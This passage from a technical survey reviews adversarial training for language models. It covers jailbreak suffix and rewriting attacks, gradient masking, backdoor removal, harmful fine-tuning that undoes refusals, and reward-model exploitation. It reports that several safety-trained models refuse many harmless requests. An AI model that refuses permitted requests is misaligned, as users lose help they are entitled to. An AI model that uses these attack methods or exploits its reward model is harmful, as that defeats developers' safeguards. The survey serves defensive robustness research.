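|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 10 | 83.7 → 84.2 | 5.4 → 9.2 |
| MRPC | 10 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 38.8 → 43.9 |
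| QNLI | 100 | 93.2 → 92.8 | 20.7 → 23.0 |
| Emotion in tweets | 200 | 92.7 → 85.7 | 6.5 → 11.8 |
| AG News, 10,000 training examples | 10 | 93.2 → 92.1 | 32.3 → 38.3 |

The gains are modest, and several are no larger than the spread between the three seeds. The best temperature also varies by dataset. On AG News with the full training set, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 29.5% to 23.5%, and Raina and colleagues don't know why.

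Adding high-temperature training to FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes from 19.5% to 25.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 88.0%. The baseline seems to be FreeLB without gradient normalisation, since its scores match that variant's earlier scores to the second decimal, so the comparison changes both the temperature and the normalisation.

It is unclear why any real gain remains. Raina and colleagues argue that wider gaps between the logits make it harder for an attack to change the label, but if training multiplies every logit by 200, it also multiplies the effect of each word substitution by 200, and the same substitutions still succeed. The benefit must therefore come from a change in what the model learns. Raina and colleagues mention a link between high temperatures and better generalisation in image models as a possible explanation.

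*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) claims "enormous robustness" for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. The claim concerns gradient-based attacks, which large logits disable, so it needs the same recalibration test before anyone relies on it.

Masking is harder to achieve against some text attacks. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports only a slight gain from distillation on two text datasets. The attack used gradients only to rank words, and the ranking stays the same when all the gradients shrink together. The ranking becomes unreliable only when the differences between gradients are too small to measure, as they were in the models with extreme confidence.

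### Could SMART and R3F have the same problem?

Raina and colleagues did not test SMART or R3F. The ascent step in SMART's published algorithm normalises the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which sets the size of the perturbation. The normalisation that caused extreme confidence applies instead to the gradient with respect to the weights, and it changes how much each batch influences the model. PGD and FreeLB also normalise their ascent steps, and recalibration left their results unchanged. R3F has no ascent step.

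The earlier benchmark showed that SMART and R3F affect calibration, but not on this scale. The standard DeBERTa model was 97% confident on average and 89% accurate, and recalibrating it made no difference to the attacks. At least in that experiment, a gap of several points was not enough to hide the signal. The robustness of SMART and R3F probably doesn't come from this effect, but confirming that would require a live attack with recalibration.

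Later comparisons that include both methods use AdvGLUE, the static set of attacked and human-checked examples. Masking can't inflate these scores, because no attack searches against the model under test. In *ROSE*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) chose AdvGLUE because automatic attacks tend to produce invalid examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds per method, and their average scores on four AdvGLUE tasks are as follows.

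| Method | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 24.8 | 55.4 |
| R-Drop | 31.4 | 55.2 |
| SMART | 35.3 | 60.0 |
| FreeLB | 37.1 | 59.2 |

SMART and FreeLB both improve on standard fine-tuning, which is evidence of a real but limited benefit. But with RoBERTa-base, most of SMART's gain comes from QQP, where accuracy rises from 19.5% to 46.6%, and its RTE score falls.

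The evidence for R3F is weaker. *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022) reports that R3F and a method that updates only some of the weights score 8 to 13 points lower than standard fine-tuning on adversarial SST-2. *IM-BERT* (2025), which takes its comparison scores from earlier papers, lists two sets of AdvGLUE averages for BERT. R3F scores 35.5 and 35.1, and SMART scores 34.3 and 35.0, so neither has a clear advantage.

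### Random noise and query limits

A defender can also use randomness to obscure the signal that guides an attack. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) introduces AdvFooler, which randomises a model's hidden representations at test time. Adding it to a FreeLB-trained model raised accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. Part of this gain could arise because the attack compares scores that now vary from one query to the next.

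*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a model that hides random words in its input. The model was more vulnerable to attacks when it averaged over several random masks than when it used only one for each prediction. The paper concludes that the model's robustness came largely from obfuscating the attack.

An attacker can counter a random defence by averaging repeated queries, but a query limit may prevent this. Suppose deleting a word lowers the confidence by 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging 25 queries reduces the noise to 0.01, which is small enough to detect the drop. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler needed about 380 queries per text against FreeLB on AG News, so repeating each one 25 times would take about 9,500. Their limit allows 2,200 for a text of average length. Under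 that limit, a random defence could appear robust only because the attacker has too few queries to average out the noise.

Li and colleagues limited the number of queries because they believe almost no model stays accurate under very large numbers of them. They also left out genetic and other population-based attacks, which were slow and did poorly within the limit. Their results therefore describe a restricted attacker, and one allowed more queries may do better. In *LBA* (2026), an attack that uses only the predicted label keeps improving as the number of queries increases. *PivotAttack* (2026) also uses only the label. Such attacks don't need confidence scores, so they offer another way to test a model whose scores are uninformative.

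According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), a defence may be masking gradients if more iterations don't make an attack more successful, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails. A defence that passes these checks isn't necessarily sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for image classifiers that passes a common five-point checklist even though its robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

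### Attacks that change the meaning

Masking makes a model look more robust than it is. Invalid adversarial examples can have the opposite effect, because when an edit to the input changes the correct answer, the test still counts the new answer as an error.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two synonym attacks and found that the substitutions often changed the meaning and introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the substitutions preserved the meaning. This held for every attack tested, whether or not the workers saw the surrounding text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) traces part of the problem to synonym lists that ignore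 the sense in which a word is used. The attacks' similarity filters miss many of these errors.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) gives a milder estimate. Its annotators rated sentiment before and after a substitution, and the judged sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of those its attack constructed.

TextFooler lowered FreeLB's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 88.7% to 19.5%, a drop of 69 points. If 29% of the attack's successes were invalid, about 20 of those points would not reflect real errors, and accuracy under valid attacks could be as high as 40%. It would probably be lower, because if a stricter filter rejected an invalid substitution, the attack might still find a valid one.

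## Do these methods carry over to generative language models?

Perturbing embeddings during training can also help models that write text, but the objectives and drawbacks differ. The main methods train on target answers, as FreeLB does, rather than penalising changed predictions, as SMART and R3F do. Random noise raised judges' ratings of a model's answers, possibly in part by making the answers longer. Adversarial perturbations made models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but also made them refuse more harmless ones.

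### What changes when the output is text

The tests of SMART and R3F on Qwen and Mistral models described earlier scored a fixed set of answer options, so they still treated the models as classifiers. A generative model writes its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, with log-probability

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Two good answers to the same prompt may share few words, so an answer can't be scored against a single correct label. Researchers often use a stronger language model to judge the answers instead.

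The attacker also has a different aim, which is to get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Suffix attacks append a string of optimised tokens to the request, and rewriting attacks rephrase it, often using a second language model. Both can change the input far more than swapping in a few synonyms would.

For generative models, clean performance has several parts. A model should keep its knowledge, which multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU measure. It should write helpful answers, which MT-Bench measures using a language model as the judge. It should also answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak but is useless.

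### NEFTune: random noise without a penalty

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this stage:

$$x' = x + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-1,1).$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the number of values per token, and $\alpha$ is 5, 10 or 15. The scaling, borrowed from FreeLB, keeps the norm of the noise at about $\alpha/\sqrt3$ regardless of text length. For 100 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, $\alpha = 5$ changes each value by up to 0.008, nearly 800 times the standard deviation of R3F's noise.

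Training then minimises the ordinary loss, $-\log p(y\mid x')$. It needs only one forward pass per example, so it costs no more than standard fine-tuning. For small noise, the average effect is to add

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{6Ld}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 L(x)$$

to the loss, where $L(x)$ is the loss on the clean embeddings. This term penalises the loss for curving upward around the training example.

The noise is still too small to turn one word into another. Jain and colleagues added it to 5,200 training examples and looked up the nearest word to each noisy embedding. No word changed for any $\alpha$ up to 15.

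The main evaluation used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The results for LLaMA-2-7B are as follows.

| Training data | Win rate, standard | Win rate, NEFTune | Characters per answer, standard | Characters per answer, NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 | 375 | 1,062 |
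| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The answers also became much longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested whether length explained the gain, using a model trained on Alpaca that had a win rate of 32.4. Asking it for a long and comprehensive response raised the win rate to 48.0, about half of the gain from NEFTune, although its answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Forcing it to keep writing until its answers were as long as NEFTune's raised the rate only to 38.6. They conclude that length alone can't explain the gain. But text written past a model's normal stopping point is likely to be padding, so neither test compares good answers of equal length.

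The size of the gain also depends on the judge. For the Alpaca-trained model in the table, NEFTune gained 35 points with GPT-4 as judge and 14 with ChatGPT. In a small human study, members of the research team compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred NEFTune in 88 pairs and the standard model in 30, so NEFTune won 75% of the pairs where they had a preference. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, NEFTune's win rate was 93%. Jain and colleagues also picked the best of three noise levels by AlpacaEval score, which inflates the reported gains somewhat.

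Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks stayed about the same, so the improvement probably comes from fuller answers rather than more knowledge. The NEFTune model also reproduced less of the exact wording of its training responses and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. Both results are consistent with noise reducing overfitting. Random noise gave a win rate of 67.5%, compared with 63.5% for a tuned version of FreeLB and 62.3% with neither, so the adversarial search may be unnecessary for this kind of gain.

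None of this is evidence that the models resist attacks. Jain and colleagues did not rigorously evaluate safety, and they warn that further tuning a chat model may make it worse at avoiding toxic output.

### Continuous adversarial training for refusals

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding-space perturbations to make refusals harder to break. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Their method, CAT, minimises

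$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x+\delta) + \log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_u}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The search for the perturbation $\delta$ is targeted, meaning that it tries to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. It takes ten ascent steps, and each token's embedding has its own $L_2$ ball. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the radius is 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length.

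The last term preserves the model's usefulness by training it on ordinary conversations $D_u$, seven for every harmful request. Without it, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues greatly reduce its influence beyond a threshold. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still describes a loss of this form, with one part for harmless responses and another for usefulness.

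A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$, through

$$h = \log\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimises $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is $h = 2$. Once the refusal has gained that much on the harmful answer, pushing further raises the loss, which limits how far the model moves from the original. (The published formula has an extra minus sign that would reverse this.)

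The table shows results for three of the models. R2D2 is an earlier method that trains on actual suffix attacks. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered | Suffix attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
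| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 10 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 60 |

(The source table labels the Zephyr CAT model as CAPO, but the text and the training settings describe CAT.)

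Training on small embedding perturbations clearly helped against suffixes made of real tokens. It helped less consistently against rewriting, and CAT did not reduce that attack's success on Phi-3-mini. This is more encouraging than the small gains against word substitutions on Rotten Tomatoes, but the task is different, since the model only has to keep refusing requests whose harmful content is still present.

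To check whether the perturbations were responsible, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the CAPO loss but without an attack. The success rate of suffix attacks fell by 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO. The SMART experiments had no such comparison. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that a single ascent step worked about as well as ten, though benchmark scores fell slightly more. They did not try random noise, so we can't tell whether the search direction matters.

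They also report a correlation of 0.99 across models between robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to suffix attacks, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models. An embedding attack with no size limit, one of the checks described in the previous section, still broke all of them. This is better evidence than the correlation that the models don't merely mask gradients.

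The method's main advantage over R2D2 is that it needs much less computation. Updating Mistral-7B on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. Over all of training, CAT needed about 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, and CAPO about 300 times fewer.

MMLU understates how much usefulness a model loses. With CAT, Zephyr's MMLU score fell by 3.6 points, or 6%, but its MT-Bench score fell by 24%. One reason is that MMLU evaluations usually omit the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns. A model can refuse most requests in a chat and still answer test questions given without the template. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in the template, the original Zephyr refused none, the version trained with CAT refused 217 and the version trained with R2D2 refused 308.

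The R2D2 model also learned to respond to phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests that began with "Could you please". Many requests in the training data are direct commands, so refusing commands was an easy way to lower the loss.

### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation into the network's hidden layers. If $f$ is the part of the model below the perturbed layer and $g$ the part above it, training solves

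$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the desired answer and $\tilde y_i$ the harmful one. The reasoning is that hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them may reach the features behind the harmful behaviour. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt.

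They protect usefulness either by alternating with training on ordinary conversations or by penalising the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on harmless data. The KL penalty generally worked better. It resembles SMART's proximal term, but its reference is the fixed original model.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. "Refusal training" uses the same refusals and harmful answers without perturbation. The last column shows results with perturbations added to both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

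| Measurement (%) | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Rewriting attack succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Suffix attack succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Refusal training achieved most of the reduction for the last two attacks without lowering MMLU. The perturbations helped further, especially against rewriting, but lowered MMLU by 2.6 points and required nine times as much computation. The success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that for some attacks, most answers the automatic grader marked as harmful were not harmful. The Llama-3 comparison also doesn't include a model trained with embedding perturbations alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers.

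They also used the method to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to harmful behaviour. Ordinary preference training on harmless answers largely failed because the trainer didn't know the trigger. Adding latent perturbations removed most of the harmful behaviour in all five models tested and lowered MMLU by less than a point. Removing knowledge was harder. After one method had made a model forget hazardous biology, retraining on two examples restored its score to the original level of about 63%, and with latent perturbations the score still recovered to 55%.

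### MixAT and what independent tests found

*MixAT* starts from the observation that an embedding ball around a harmful request doesn't contain its rephrasings. *MixAT* (2025) therefore rephrases the request first and then perturbs the result. The set of training inputs for a request $x$ is

$$\big\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\big\},$$

where $R(x)$ contains persuasive paraphrases of $x$. Half of the batches use paraphrases and the other half use the plain requests. The loss is the same as in CAT, including the term on ordinary conversations. This follows the same logic as the synonym hulls described earlier, since the training region has to contain what an attacker can actually write.

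The evaluation is also stricter. A model fails on a harmful request if any of seven kinds of prompt, from the plain request to versions with optimised suffixes, gets a harmful answer. To measure needless refusals, the evaluation uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to trigger them. The table compares models that the researchers trained themselves.

| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 100) | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests broken |
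|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 56.2 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 54.5 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, latent | 55.4 | 62.1 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 55.8 | 54.3 | 74.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 60.8 | 73.3 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 58.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, latent | 55.9 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 59.1 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
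| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 77.7 | 85.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 76.5 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, latent | 72.7 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 75.6 | 62.3 | 40.4 | 15.0 |

Under this test, CAT and latent training protect much less than their original evaluations suggest. With CAT, only 5% of suffix attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeed, but one kind of rewriting attack succeeds on 72.5% of the requests. An attacker can choose the method that works, so the combined figure is more relevant.

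MixAT is far more robust, and the gap is too large to be explained by the sample of only 40 requests. But the paper bases its claim of a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT lowers MMLU by only two points, yet the model refuses about 60% of the harmless XSTest requests and loses 23 points on MT-Bench. XSTest requests are unusually tricky, so the model would refuse less often in ordinary use. On an easier set of 40 harmless questions, it refused four.

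The embedding perturbations seem to cause many of these refusals. When trained on paraphrases alone, Zephyr answered 94% of the XSTest requests and Llama-3-8B answered 84%. The overlap described in the section on the trade-off probably explains this. A harmless question about how to kill a computer process may lie close to a harmful request in embedding space, and training on a ball around the harmful request would then teach the model to refuse both. But paraphrases alone didn't make the models secure, since attackers could still get answers to at least 70% of the harmful requests.

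Some of these results are hard to reproduce. Against the released Zephyr CAT model, the same kind of rewriting attack succeeded on 10% of requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' test but 42.5% in *MixAT*. For R2D2, the figures were 60% and 7.5%. The released latent-trained Llama-3 model had a combined score of 40%, but retraining it from the public code gave 67.5%. The released model also answered only 63.6% of the XSTest requests, although Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% on their own harmless requests.

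Adapting the attack to the model during training improved robustness. When the researchers instead generated all the adversarial examples in advance against the original model, the share of broken requests rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The text gives 12.5% for Zephyr's standard MixAT model, but the main table gives 15%.) Adding suffix attacks to the training data cut the share on Zephyr from 15% to 7.5% but raised the estimated training cost from about $11 to $80.

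A developer can also adjust the trade-off after training. MixAT stores its changes in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. Multiplying these weights by a number between 0.5 and 1 maintained good robustness with little loss of usefulness, but multiplying them by more than 1 made the model refuse many more requests.

Sampling adds a risk that classifiers don't have. A chatbot usually picks each token at random from its predicted distribution, and the temperature controls how varied the choices are. Raising the temperature barely changed MixAT's average rate of harmful answers, but it raised the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. Testing only one answer per request therefore underestimates how often a persistent attacker can succeed.

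### Vaccine: protecting refusals from later fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A small amount of harmful data can undo the model's refusals while hardly changing its accuracy on the customer's task, so the damage is easy to miss. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) try to prevent this during the alignment stage, when the company trains the model to refuse and has not yet seen the customer's data.

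They measured how far the outputs of the attention layers moved during customer fine-tuning, using the company's own safety examples as inputs. The more harmful data the customer included, the further these hidden embeddings moved. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep giving safe answers when an adversary perturbs every layer:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{L}\big(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{L}\big).$$

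Here $\epsilon_l$ is the vector added to the output of layer $l$, and $\rho$ limits the combined length over all $L$ layers. For small perturbations, the worst case has a simple form:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_l \mathcal{L}}{\|(\nabla_1\mathcal{L},\dots,\nabla_L\mathcal{L})\|_2}.$$

This is a single ascent step that divides the budget between layers in proportion to their gradients. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes. Unlike CAT's, the objective has no term for ordinary conversations.

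Compared with standard alignment, Vaccine lowered the rate of harmful answers after customer fine-tuning by up to 9.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the customer's task by up to 1.8 points. This extra protection is modest next to that of standard alignment, which lowered the rate of harmful answers by more than 30 points relative to a model with no safety training.

It is also unclear whether the movement of the embeddings causes the harm. Movement and harm increase together, but a customer's data could affect both. The distance the embeddings move is a weak measure of lost information, as the section on R3F explained.

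Perturbing every layer also uses a lot of memory, because the GPU has to store gradients and perturbations for all of them. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) examines whether perturbing only a few selected layers is enough. Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to run the method on consumer graphics cards.

### Models that score text

Language models also rank search results and grade the answers of other models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three types. Retrievers find relevant passages in a large collection, rerankers sort the passages found, and reward models score a chatbot's answers. Each gives a text a single score, which makes failure easy to define as scoring an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or a worse answer above a better one.

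Their version of PGD takes one ascent step to find a perturbed input, then adds the loss on that input to the loss on the clean input. The table compares it with training without attacks and with training on examples that contain inserted text. "Edits needed" is the average number of simple typing or word changes before an attack succeeds, capped at 512. The last three columns show how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raises its score, which should not happen.

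| Model | Effectiveness, standard → PGD | Edits needed, standard → PGD | Insertion succeeds, standard | Insertion succeeds, PGD | Insertion succeeds, trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 57.0 → 58.1 | 63 → 80 | 31.2% | 28.2% | 10.2% |
| Reranker | 61.5 → 62.2 | 122 → 168 | 21.1% | 20.1% | 0.2% |
| Reward model | 63.3 → 63.3 | 98 → 148 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

PGD made the models harder to fool with small edits and slightly improved the two search models on their ordinary tasks. These results are closer to those for classifiers than to those for chatbots, probably because these models, unlike chatbots, can't refuse to answer, so training can't make them more robust by making them refuse more often.

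But PGD did little against inserted text. When an attacker copied the search query into an irrelevant passage, the PGD-trained reranker was fooled slightly more often than the standard one (3.3% against 3.1%). Increasing the perturbation radius made sentence insertion less successful against the retriever but had no reliable effect on the reward model. PGD training covers only perturbations within that radius of the existing tokens, not the new tokens that an inserted sentence adds. Training on inserted text worked much better, although it made the reranker slightly easier to fool with small edits.

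Even attacks using small edits fooled the PGD-trained models in at least 89% of cases when allowed up to 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues point out that a smaller limit would have made the models look much more robust, which is the same problem as with the query limits discussed earlier.

Combining PGD with training on edits and insertions gave the broadest protection. For the reward model, it lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93% to 63% and of sentence insertion to 0.03%, while effectiveness fell from 63.3 to 62.9. A chatbot trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as an attacker would. Tamber and colleagues therefore also used reward models trained this way to train a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model preferred the chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with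 the standard reward model in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant.
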